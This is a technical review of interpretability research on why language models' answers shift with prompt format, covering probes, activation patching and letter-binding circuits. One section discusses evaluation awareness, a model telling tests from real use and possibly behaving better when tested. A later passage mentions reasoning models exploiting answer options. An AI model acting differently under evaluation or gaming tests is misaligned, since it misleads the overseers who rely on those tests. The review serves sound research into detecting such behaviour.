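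The distances are hard to interpret because hidden states usually get longer from layer to layer as each layer adds to them. Two vectors at a fixed angle of 20° are 1.7 apart if both have length 5, and 69 apart if both have length 200. For ResNet, Liu and Chu removed this effect by scaling every vector to length 1, which limits distances to 2. They can't have done the same for the language models, where they report a distance of 70, so the comparison between clustering and dispersal uses two different measures. ResNet's distances also rose again in its final stage. Clustering is also relative, so versions of one question may be 70 apart and still form a cluster if different questions are 150 apart.

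In the appendix, Liu and Chu repeated the analysis with other target tokens, which directly tests whether the bound tracks sensitivity. When the target was a digit instead of an option letter, the bound was higher but the actual change in log-likelihood was much lower. They explain that digits have low probabilities, which leave less room for differences. That doesn't follow for log-likelihoods, where a fall in probability from 0.001 to 0.0001 counts as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.09.

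### Which edits move the hidden state most

Liu and Chu also ranked seven kinds of edit by the distance they produce.

| Edits compared | Larger distance | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the answering instruction to the start, or adding a word such as "now" | Moving the instruction | All models and benchmarks |
| Typos, changes of spacing, casing and punctuation, or paraphrases | Typos, then spacing, casing and punctuation, then paraphrases | Most cases |
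| A synonym in the first or second half of the template | Second half in Pythia and the smaller Qwen and Llama models, first half in Qwen1.5-4B | No pattern in GPT-2 |
| Synonyms, or edits that shift the position of words | The paper contradicts itself | – |

In the last comparison, the main text states that edits that shift words produce larger distances than synonyms do, with Qwen1.5-4B as the example. The appendix states the opposite for "all cases", but also that all its results agree with the main text. One of the two statements about distances is probably a slip, but the comparison can't be used until the contradiction is resolved.

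The ranking is based on distances, and Liu and Chu infer from the bound that larger distances mean a greater risk of sensitivity. Accuracy doesn't always follow the same order. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, extra spaces and other padding lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by more than twice as many points as typos did. The two studies used different edits, so the comparison is rough, but it shows why distances need to be checked against the model's answers.

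### PromptSensiScore

To connect the bound with behaviour, Liu and Chu compared it with PromptSensiScore, a measure introduced by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, which is also the source of the 12 templates. Where POSIX compares log-likelihoods, PromptSensiScore compares only the quality of replies. For one question with $N$ prompts, it averages the difference over all pairs:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |Y_i - Y_j|}{N(N-1)/2}$$

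$Y_i$ is 1 if the reply to prompt $i$ is correct and 0 if it is wrong, or a score between 0 and 1 for open-ended tasks. The average of $S$ over all questions is the PromptSensiScore. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If 11 replies are correct and one is wrong, 11 pairs differ and $S$ is 0.17. If six are correct and six are wrong, 36 pairs differ and $S$ is 0.55, the highest possible value for right-or-wrong answers. A switch from one wrong answer to another doesn't raise $S$, and a model that always chooses the same letter scores zero. Zhuo and colleagues regard values below 0.1 as robust.

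They tested eight open models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that a model could be steady on one task and unsteady on another. For example, Qwen1.5-14B-Chat was steady on CommonsenseQA but the most sensitive of all on competition mathematics. Adding worked examples made models steadier, and the first example helped most. Models were also steadier on questions where they gave the correct answer a high probability.

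Liu and Chu found that the bound, averaged over layers, correlated positively with PromptSensiScore within each model family. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient, and each family contains only two or three models.

Confidence could produce this correlation without any role for distance. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ and $z_i$ its logit, the gradient of the correct token's log-likelihood has these entries:

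$$\frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_y} = 1 - p_y, \qquad \frac{\partial \log p_y}{\partial z_i} = -p_i \quad (i \neq y)$$

When the correct letter and a rival each have a probability of 50%, this gradient has length 0.71. When the correct letter has 99% and the rival 1%, the length is 0.014, about fifty times smaller. The gradient with respect to a hidden state comes from passing these values back through the layers, so it usually shrinks as well. A confident model therefore tends to have a small bound, and Zhuo and colleagues had found that confident answers are steadier. Testing whether distance adds anything beyond confidence would require comparing questions that the model answers with equal confidence.

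### Templates and questions

Another result seems to show that how a question is presented matters more than the question itself. Liu and Chu fitted a regression that predicts the next token's logit from the template and the question, then divided the variance between the two. Templates explained more of the variance than questions did, usually by a wide margin, in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

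But a template can raise or lower the logits of all option letters together, which leaves the choice between them unchanged. The table shows invented logits for two questions with two options each.

| Question | Template | Correct letter | Wrong letter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 8.0 | 6.0 | Correct |
| 1 | Y | 4.0 | 2.0 | Correct |
| 2 | X | 7.0 | 7.5 | Wrong |
| 2 | Y | 3.0 | 3.5 | Wrong |

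The template accounts for 94% of the variance in the correct letter's logit (a sum of squares of 16 out of 17), and the question accounts for 6%. Yet the model gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong with every template. The question accounts for all the variance in the difference between the two letters' logits.

The same shift affects log-likelihoods when other tokens compete with the letters. Suppose these other tokens have the same total weight as one token with a logit of 7.0. In question 1, the correct letter's probability is then 67% with template X and 5% with template Y, a change of 2.65 in log-likelihood. Liu and Chu measured an average change of 2.49 in Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, and a change of that size could flip many answers or none.

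The 12 templates probably shift the log-likelihoods of all the answer letters together, because they end differently. Some end in "Answer:", some end directly after the last option, and others end with an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. A letter is a natural next token after "Answer:" but much less so after the last option. The appendix is consistent with this, since the log-likelihoods of correct and incorrect letters changed by similar amounts. However, it reports only the size of the changes, so it can't show whether they were in the same direction.

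A regression with separate terms for template and question would also miss that a template can help on one question and hurt on another, which is the effect that matters most for format sensitivity. Sadrieh attributed more than half of the per-question variability to such interactions between template and question.

### Overwriting one hidden state with another

Liu and Chu's best evidence comes from a form of activation patching. They ran the model on prompt A, replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from prompt B, and let the later layers continue. This reduces the distance between the two hidden states at that layer to zero. In Qwen1.5-4B on ARC-Challenge, the average difference in log-likelihood between the two prompts changed as follows.

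| Where the hidden state was replaced | Difference in log-likelihood | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 2.49 | 100% |
| A quarter of the way through the layers | 1.66 | 67% |
| Halfway | 1.06 | 43% |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.73 | 29% |

All 11 models showed the same pattern on all four benchmarks. This is causal evidence that the replaced vector carries part of the difference between the prompts, and that this part grows in later layers.

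The experiment also exposes a gap in the derivation, which treats the output as a function of a single vector. That is true only after the last layer. When the distance was zero, the bound was also zero, but the outputs still differed by 1.66, only a third less than the original difference. The remaining difference must come from vectors that the researchers left in place, most likely those at earlier positions in the prompt, which can still affect later layers through attention.

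For the same reason, the pattern across depths is weak evidence about distance. Replacing the final vector at the last position would make the two outputs identical in any model of this type, because the output depends on nothing else. To test the effect of distance, a researcher would need a control that moves prompt A's hidden state as far as the replacement does, but in a random direction. If the output hardly changed, the direction of the difference would matter more than its length.

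### Evaluation awareness or benchmark format

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability. High accuracy shows that a property can be predicted from the hidden state, but not that the model uses this property or that the probe detects the one the researcher had in mind. The probe may be detecting format instead, since Sclar and colleagues could tell ten formats apart almost perfectly from LLaMA-2-7B's last hidden state.

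This problem affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave better in tests than in deployment, so several groups have trained probes to detect this awareness. These groups usually contrast benchmark questions with messages from real users, but the two differ in format as well as purpose.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a two-by-two design in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The two benchmark-format groups were questions from standard benchmarks and real user prompts from the ShareGPT collection that another model had rewritten as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. The two conversational groups were original ShareGPT prompts and the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning. Devbunova trained the standard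 probe only on benchmark questions and original user prompts, matched in length, and a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the percentage of each group that the probes classified as evaluations at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual openings | User prompts | User prompts in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
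| Trained on all four groups | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The standard probe responded almost entirely to format. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had practically no effect, so the cue was the template rather than the style. Answers that the rewriting model had accidentally filled in weren't responsible either, since the probe classified only 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluations before Devbunova removed those answers.

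Devbunova interprets the 7.2% as a sign that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals the answer. But the second probe's training and test prompts came from the same collections, in an 80/20 split, so it could have learned to tell MMLU and MuTual from ShareGPT and the rewriting model's prose. The probe classified every MuTual prompt as an evaluation, which makes this more plausible, because each prompt is a single opening line from a conversation and contains little to mark it as a test. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts, so the probe could have used length.

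Such a result is easy to obtain in a space with thousands of dimensions, because a linear classifier can divide four compact clusters into any two pairs, provided that their centres don't lie in one plane. A useful control would be a probe trained on a meaningless pairing, with benchmark questions and original user prompts on one side and the other two groups on the other. If this probe worked equally well, the 7.2% would not be evidence of evaluation awareness.

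Devbunova tested both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two unseen collections of harmful requests for testing safety. Neither probe classified any of the 920 prompts as an evaluation. This would be expected if the second probe had learned particular datasets, although harmful requests may also look like ordinary misuse.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts and evaluating it on four separate datasets. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, but one is framed as a test and the other as a request for help. The probe can't learn to recognise the four datasets, though it can still learn the words that identify a prompt as a test.

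*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines how much the wording of the prompt matters. It crosses six ways of announcing a test with six ways of describing ordinary use, holding the task text fixed. For each of the 36 combinations, the probe direction was the average hidden state under one framing minus the average under the other. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while the cosine between directions from different pairs of framings was only 0.37.

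Larger models appeared more aware of being tested under some framings and less aware under others. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between probe score and model size was positive for 21 combinations and negative for 15, ranging from −0.99 to 0.94. Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Four models are too few to estimate that share precisely, but the sign of the correlation also depended on the framing in two other model families.

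### When the probe is right and the reply is wrong

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, a study of 37 open models. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, where 0.5 is chance. When the models classified the prompts themselves, the best AUROC was 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts but 0.491 on Devbunova's prompts. Much of the models' apparent ability to recognise tests therefore came from format.

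The same study argues that hidden states contain a signal that persists when the format changes. Its main evidence is a probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, trained on questions from a situational-awareness benchmark and tested on altered versions of held-out questions.

| Version of the prompt | Accuracy of the model's replies | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.5% | 0.996 |
| JSON instruction added at the end | 51.0% | 0.983 |
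| Statement at the start that the assistant is being tested | 42.7% | 0.991 |
| The same statement with a warning about retraining | 33.8% | 0.991 |

Nayan and colleagues conclude that the changes damage the model's answer but leave its internal representation intact. However, these versions add the same text to every prompt and leave the question itself unchanged, so the probe can still use any difference in wording between the two classes. That difference is large on this benchmark. Noël showed that a classifier using only which words a prompt contains reaches an AUROC of 0.993.

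Another, more ordinary explanation for the fall in accuracy is that "testing" is a reasonable answer once the prompt says the model is being tested, even if the benchmark labels the question "deployment". With the shorter statement, Gemma's accuracy rose by 27.5 points on testing questions and fell by 57 on deployment questions. The model's answers reflected the added sentence, while the probe still predicted the original label.

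Probes did much worse on Devbunova's prompts, where format and purpose vary separately. Nayan and colleagues built these probes from contrasting pairs of prompts for ten Gemma models. Each model's best layer had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75, but the average over layers was between 0.46 and 0.60. Choosing the best of 25 or more layers on the test data inflates the result, so these figures support at most a weak signal independent of format.

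### Knowledge that replies omit

Probes can also suggest that a model encodes information that it fails to produce in its output. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen, 2026) studied 27 mythological roles, such as the sun god, in ten cultures. It tested 18 open models with up to about 35 billion parameters in three ways. A probe predicted the culture from the hidden states for a sentence such as "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god". In a selection task with letter scoring, the model chose a culture's figure from ten names, one per culture. In free generation, the model had to supply the name itself.

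| Model | Probe | Selection | Free generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 models | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Phi-4 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

Chance is 0.10 for both the probe and selection. Chelombitko and colleagues conclude that the models represent the cultural knowledge but lose it when they generate a reply.

However, the probe predicts the culture from the name, while the model has to produce a name from the culture. A person may recognise Väinämöinen as Finnish without being able to recall the name. Spelling also carries much of the information about a name's culture. A classifier that sees only short sequences of letters reaches 0.60, so only the remaining 0.19 of the probe's average accuracy needs another explanation.

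Selection and free generation are more closely comparable, because both require the model to identify the name belonging to a given culture and role. The 41-point difference between them is a large effect of task format. It resembles the gap that Ran and colleagues found between multiple choice and calculation, and part of it has the same cause, because listing ten names removes the need to recall one.

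Results for individual models also show that a probe's accuracy isn't an upper limit on a model's knowledge. Gemma-4-31B selected the right name far more often than the probe identified the right culture. The probe did better than Llama-3.2-1B's own selections, but a letter was rarely that model's natural reply, so its selection score is a poor measure of its knowledge.

The researchers worded each question five ways in English and five ways in a language linked to the culture. When a model gave wrong names for all five wordings in one language, the first words of those names agreed only 1.1% of the time. This looks more like uncertainty than like one dominant name suppressing the right one. Researchers could test for suppression directly by training a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question and checking whether it can identify the correct name when the model goes on to write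 a wrong one.

### Predicting which questions are sensitive

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, used a probe to predict a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details. They wrote 155 groups of four physics problems that differ only in one such detail, and used a computer algebra system to confirm that it can't affect the answer. In one group, the model must calculate an object's kinetic energy, but the prompt also gives the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly every time, but the log-likelihood of the correct answer fell by 1.03 when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres. They called a group sensitive if the log-likelihood fell by at least 0.5 from the first version to any other. By this standard, Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 groups and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32, with only 25 groups in common.

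Most of these edits change the prompt's content. The edit closest to a format change restates a quantity in equivalent units, such as 200 W as 0.2 kW. Qwen was sensitive on all five groups of this kind, with an average fall of 9.0. Five groups is a small sample, and part of the fall may come from scoring one fixed answer text, if changing the units in the prompt leads the model to change the units in its answer.

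The probe used Qwen's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before any reply, to predict which groups were sensitive, with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier given only the words of the prompt reached 0.651. Another classifier, based on the entropy of the next-token distribution, reached 0.727 without using hidden states. The 95% interval for the difference in AUROC between the probe and this second classifier ran from −0.074 to 0.141, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. Mishra and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer correctly. It identified the sensitive groups with an AUROC of 0.766, slightly higher than that of the probe built to identify them.

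## Evidence from interventions: how a model turns an answer into a letter

In multiple choice, a model that favours Jupiter must also find the letter printed next to "Jupiter" and output it, a step called symbol binding that free text doesn't require. Some models have the knowledge but can't do the binding. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested three sizes of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model, on MMLU. The model with 7 billion parameters scored 26% by letter, about the same as guessing, and 32% by answer text. The model with 70 billion scored 68% by letter and 65% by answer text. On an artificial task that only asked which option repeated a given word, the smaller models divided their probability evenly among the four letters, which shows they had learned to answer with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

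*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap with questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" All the models tested could write the colour with 100% accuracy, so any failure to give its letter came from the multiple-choice format. Olmo 7B learned to give the correct letter abruptly, going from near chance to near 100% accuracy between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps.

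### Patching and ablation on one question

Activation patching compares two runs whose correct letters differ. For the question about the largest planet, a researcher could use these prompts.

| Run | Options in the order printed | Correct letter | Place of "Jupiter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | A. Saturn, B. Jupiter, C. Neptune, D. Earth | B | Second |
| Corrupted, texts swapped | A. Jupiter, B. Saturn, C. Neptune, D. Earth | A | First |
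| Corrupted, letters swapped | B. Saturn, A. Jupiter, C. Neptune, D. Earth | A | Second |

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the clean prompt and save the model's internal activations.
2. Run a corrupted prompt and record the logit of B, the clean answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one.
4. Calculate how much of the difference between the runs the replacement restored:

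$$\text{recovery} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}}{z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

Here $z$ is the logit of B in each run. If $z$ is 12 in the clean run, 8 in the corrupted run and 11 after patching, recovery is 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch did not change B's logit, and a value above 1 means the patch raised it above its clean level.

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two runs. A head that encodes only "the second option is right" has the same output in the clean run and the run with swapped letters, so patching it between those runs has no effect. Neither pair of runs can show where the model stores its knowledge of planets, because every run uses the same knowledge.

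Ablation tests a component by removing its contribution and checking whether accuracy falls. The researcher replaces the component's output with zeros, its average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt. Zeros may push later layers into a state that never occurs in normal use. Later components can also compensate for the change, so a small effect doesn't prove that the ablated component is unimportant.

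### Correct-letter heads in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues applied these methods to Chinchilla 70B, using six MMLU topics on which it did well. Each of the model's 80 layers has 64 attention heads and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token position separately. Of these components, 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's logit. Patching all 45 together recovered most of the model's accuracy.

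Some of these heads, which Lieberum and colleagues called correct-letter heads, attended from the last position to the letter of the correct option and copied it to the output. Other heads, the content gatherers, attended from the last position to the end of the correct option's text. The most important content gatherer, in layer 24, had little direct effect on the logits but a large total effect, because its output determined where the correct-letter heads attended. In the planet question, a content gatherer would copy information from the end of "Jupiter", and correct-letter heads would use it to attend to the letter B.

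Elsewhere in the circuit, some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option was correct, and most of the 13 MLPs favoured one or two letters. When B was correct, patching almost any of the 45 components on its own lowered B's logit, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The researchers then changed the prompts to see what the correct-letter heads were matching. On ordinary questions, they could compress the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without loss. The compressed version worked equally well when full stops or semicolons replaced the line breaks between options. With random capital letters such as O, E, B and P as labels, it recovered only a third to a half of the loss. These heads therefore seem to use both an option's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

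When the answer options were labelled 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The numbered prompts also used different punctuation and a different final line, so the numbers may not be the only cause.

### How newer models handle unusual labels

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched the hidden state at the last position from one run into another, one layer at a time, in instruction-tuned versions of Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They used only questions that the model answered correctly in both runs. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, replacing the state after layer 24 switched the answer to the other run's letter, both for colours and for HellaSwag. The effect came from a single attention head.

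The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state to see which tokens score highest. The correct letter's logit rose most at layers 26 and 29, after the layer that determined the answer. Only one to four of the 32 attention heads in each layer noticeably affected any letter. The MLPs raised the logits of all four letters together, while attention raised the correct letter's logit above the others.

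When the labels were Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave some probability to A, B, C and D. The correct symbol took over abruptly at layer 29 in Olmo and layer 23 in Qwen. Patching confirmed that Olmo switched to the unusual symbol only at layer 29. Layer 29 was also decisive when the researchers patched between lettered and numbered versions of a question that had the correct option in the same place. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's place and layer 29 encodes the symbol found there. This late switch could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels, but the experiments included only correct answers.

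### Deciding and binding

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this separation of place and symbol directly. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers) 2,365 school science questions from ARC-Easy and 100 questions of the form "This object is white. What color is this object?" Each prompt ended with "Answer: (", so the next token should be a letter.

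They first trained a linear probe to predict whether an option was correct, using the hidden state at the line break after that option. The probe became more accurate in deeper layers. Without retraining, it also ranked the correct option first every time when the options were colours, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. This perfect score is weaker evidence because the correct colour is the only one mentioned in the question, so a probe that detected similarity to the question would do just as well.

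A second probe predicted which of the four options was correct, using positions after the whole list. In ordinary prompts the second option is always B, so this probe could rely on either an option's place in the list or its letter. Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters, kept the option texts in place, and ran the same probe again.

| Position of the hidden state | Predicting the correct option's place | Predicting its letter |
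|---|---|---|
| Line break after the last option | Accurate in middle layers | Fails in all layers |
| "Answer: (" | Fails close to the output | Nearly perfect in late layers |

They conclude that the model selects an option by its position soon after processing the list, then converts that choice into a letter just before the output.

To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers also patched it. Let $w$ be the direction of the first probe, scaled to length 1. They changed only the part of the hidden state that lies along $w$:

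$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{corrupt}} + (w \cdot h_{\text{clean}} - w \cdot h_{\text{corrupt}})\, w$$

If the clean state scores 5 along $w$ and the corrupted state scores −1, the patch adds 6 along $w$ and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. The researchers patched the line breaks after the two swapped options. They matched options between the runs either by text, so that Jupiter's score went to Jupiter, or by letter, so that B's score went to B. The table gives the average recovery, with results from patching whole hidden states for comparison.

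| What they patched | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.28 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Score only, matched by letter | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Whole state, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Whole state, matched by letter | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

A score that marks an option as correct would also transfer only when matched by letter, so this result does not establish Wong and colleagues' inference that the score is tied to the letter. Jupiter is correct in both runs, so matching by text gives it roughly the score it already had. Matching by letter gives Saturn the high score and Jupiter the low one. Saturn is labelled B in both corrupted prompts, so a model that outputs the letter of the highest-scoring option will now answer B. The experiment is therefore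 good causal evidence that these scores influence the choice, and the effect is about twice as large in Llama as in Qwen.

In the whole-state experiments, swapping only the letters left "Jupiter" in second place, so the states after it in the two prompts differed only because of the letters. Inserting the clean state fully restored B's logit in Llama and about three quarters of the difference in Qwen, even though the prompt now labelled Jupiter as A. The line break after an option must therefore already carry information about its letter, and the model seems to store this binding between option and letter early and retrieve it late.

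The evidence for a single decision between these two steps is weaker. When the researchers patched the second probe's directions at the end of the list, the effect on the answer was negligible. The effect grew at the colon and exceeded 1 at the final bracket, where a large effect is unsurprising because the hidden state there produces the next token. The place of the correct option can be decoded at the end of the list, but the model may get its answer from the scores at the individual options instead.

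### The heads that choose between options

Later work identified attention heads that could connect the option scores to the output. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied four open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They added a misleading passage to factual questions, kept the cases where it changed the model's answer, and patched in heads from a run with a neutral sentence in place of the passage. In Llama 3 8B, restoring one head in layer 17 raised the probability of the correct option by 47.3 points on average. Restoring only that head's attention weights, with the value vectors unchanged, raised it by 42.1 points, so most of the effect came from where the head attended. Su and colleagues' study of separators did not include this kind of test.

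These "decision heads" attended mainly to the line break at the end of an option rather than to its letter, so they resemble content gatherers more than correct-letter heads. They copied information about the option's identity already present at the line break, which is consistent with the whole-state patches of Wong and colleagues. The same Llama head also had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads when the added text was legitimate evidence, so its role isn't limited to persuasion. But Sun and colleagues changed the prompt's content, so their result shows a route by which a format could change the answer, not that formats act through it.

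### Preferences for particular letters

A model's bias towards one letter can change its answer even when it would otherwise choose the right text. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) measured this bias in 20 models by moving every correct answer to the same letter. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of these models on MMLU.

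| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct | 51.5 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 55.7 | 69.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 64.0 | 61.5 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.2 | 65.3 | 68.5 | 74.2 | 60.9 |

The preferred letter differed between models, even within a family trained on the same data, and worked examples could change it. These figures all come from the first token, which Wang and colleagues found may not match the written answer.

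Zheng and colleagues treat the probability that a model chooses a letter as proportional to its prior preference for that letter multiplied by its preference for the attached text.

| Option | Preference for the text | Preference for the letter | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Saturn | 0.60 × ⅓ = 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| B. Jupiter | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| C. Neptune | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| D. Earth | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |

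The model prefers "Jupiter" to "Saturn" three to one but answers A. Swapping the two texts raises Jupiter's product to 0.300, and the model answers correctly. Reordering the options can therefore change accuracy without changing the model's preference among the texts.

The preference could be for the letter A or for the first place in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by the letter of the correct answer and measured the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, it was 5.5 points. Shuffling the letters, so that A could label any place, left it at 5.1, while removing them reduced it to 1.0. This suggests that the letters cause the imbalance, although removing them also required the model to write out its chosen option. In Llama 2 13B and 70B, removing the letters slightly increased the imbalance on MMLU and ARC, so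 place can matter too.

### Relabelling and reordering

Changing the set of labels can also make binding harder. In *Option Symbol Matters*, Yang, Jian and Li (2025) compared four label sets on RACE-Middle, a reading test for school pupils. The table gives percentage accuracy.

| Model | A–D | 1–4 | i–iv | x1–x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.9 | 39.1 | 26.0 | 49.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.4 | 79.3 | 54.5 | 79.0 |
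| Llama 3 8B | 78.5 | 76.7 | 65.7 | 77.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.8 | 82.9 | 80.1 | 84.5 |

Llama 2 7B did little better than guessing when Roman numerals labelled the answer options. Yang and colleagues used patching to find the 32 heads in this model that reacted most to a change of labels, then set their outputs to zero. Accuracy rose to 35.8% with Roman numerals but fell to 43.7% with A–D, and the gap between the best and worst labels narrowed from 23.5 to 10.9 points. The heads therefore seem both to contribute to label sensitivity and to carry useful information about the answer. The main results include no comparison with zeroing 32 randomly chosen heads, which would show how specific the effect is.

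The heads with the largest effects attended mostly to the option labels, and Yang and colleagues attribute the bias to this narrow focus. But Chinchilla's correct-letter heads also attend to labels, and they produce the right letter by doing so. Attention to labels is therefore not enough to show that a head is biased.

Reordering whole parts of the prompt has a different effect, because a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) compared prompts that put a reading passage before the question and options with prompts that put it after them. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options without access to it. Blocking attention from the options to the passage in passage-first prompts lowered average accuracy over 21 models by 26.8 points, to 42.5%. Copying the options' hidden states from passage-first prompts into passage-last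 prompts raised accuracy by 6.0 points. This is direct evidence that information stored at the options affects the answer.

However, scores at the options can't be the only mechanism. The LessWrong post *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice* tested Llama 3 models on prompts that listed the options before the question. A model can't mark an option as correct before it has processed the question, yet Llama 3.1 70B Instruct got 91.8% of ARC-Easy questions right, compared with 98.6% in the usual order. Nearly the same attention heads had the largest direct effects on the answer in both orders.

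The post compared heads only where accuracy exceeded 90% in both orders. It describes the accuracy loss from putting the options first as small, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% in one domain. Scores at the options may matter most in the cases it left out. Its method also measures only direct effects on the logits, so it could miss heads like the main content gatherer in Chinchilla, which works through other heads. The model may use the same final step to produce a letter in both orders but select the text differently.

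### Wrong letters, free text and long reasoning

These experiments show how a model could score the right text highest and still give the wrong letter, but not how often this causes real errors. Wiegreffe and colleagues excluded wrong answers from their patching. Wong and colleagues describe their probes' target both as the correct option and as the option the model will select, which differ only when the model is wrong. A better test would take questions that a model gets right under one set of labels and wrong under another, and check whether the correct text still has the highest score in the failed run. If it does, the error probably arises in binding the text to its letter; otherwise, the labels have also affected how the model compares the texts.

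Binding can't explain failures in free text, where there is no letter to retrieve. It is also unclear how the two-stage account applies to models that reason at length before answering. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks, with and without access to the options during reasoning, and found that reasoning models were especially good at exploiting the options. These models may eliminate choices or work backwards over hundreds of tokens, whereas the patching studies examined models that output a letter immediately.

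A reasoning model may already have written "Jupiter" or even "B" before it gives its final letter, so the last step may be simple copying. A researcher could test this by swapping the scores at the options after the model has written its reasoning. If the final letter stayed the same, the model would no longer be relying on those scores, and the explanation for a format effect would have to come from the reasoning text.

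## Evidence from interventions: whether two formats use the same machinery

Patching can also compare two formats of the same task. If a model uses the same components in both formats but activates them more weakly in one, strengthening them should repair its failures there. If it uses different components, a repair that works in one format may do nothing in the other. Two recent studies seem to disagree about this. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found that instructions and worked examples depend on mostly different attention heads. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found that the two kinds of prompt share most of the heads that describe the task. (This is not the team that studied option labels.)

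### Function vectors

The debate starts with *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Suppose a prompt contains "hot: cold", "big: small" and then "clean:". A model that answers "dirty" must have inferred from the examples that it should give opposites. Todd and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry this information to the last position in the prompt.

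For each head $h$ and task $t$, they averaged the head's output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts that the model answered correctly:

$$\bar{a}_h^t = \frac{1}{|P_t|} \sum_{p \in P_t} a_h(p)$$

They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output with its average. The head's causal effect is the resulting rise in the probability of the correct answer $y$ after the shuffled prompt $\tilde{p}$:

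$$\text{effect}(h) = P(y \mid \tilde{p},\, a_h := \bar{a}_h^t) - P(y \mid \tilde{p})$$

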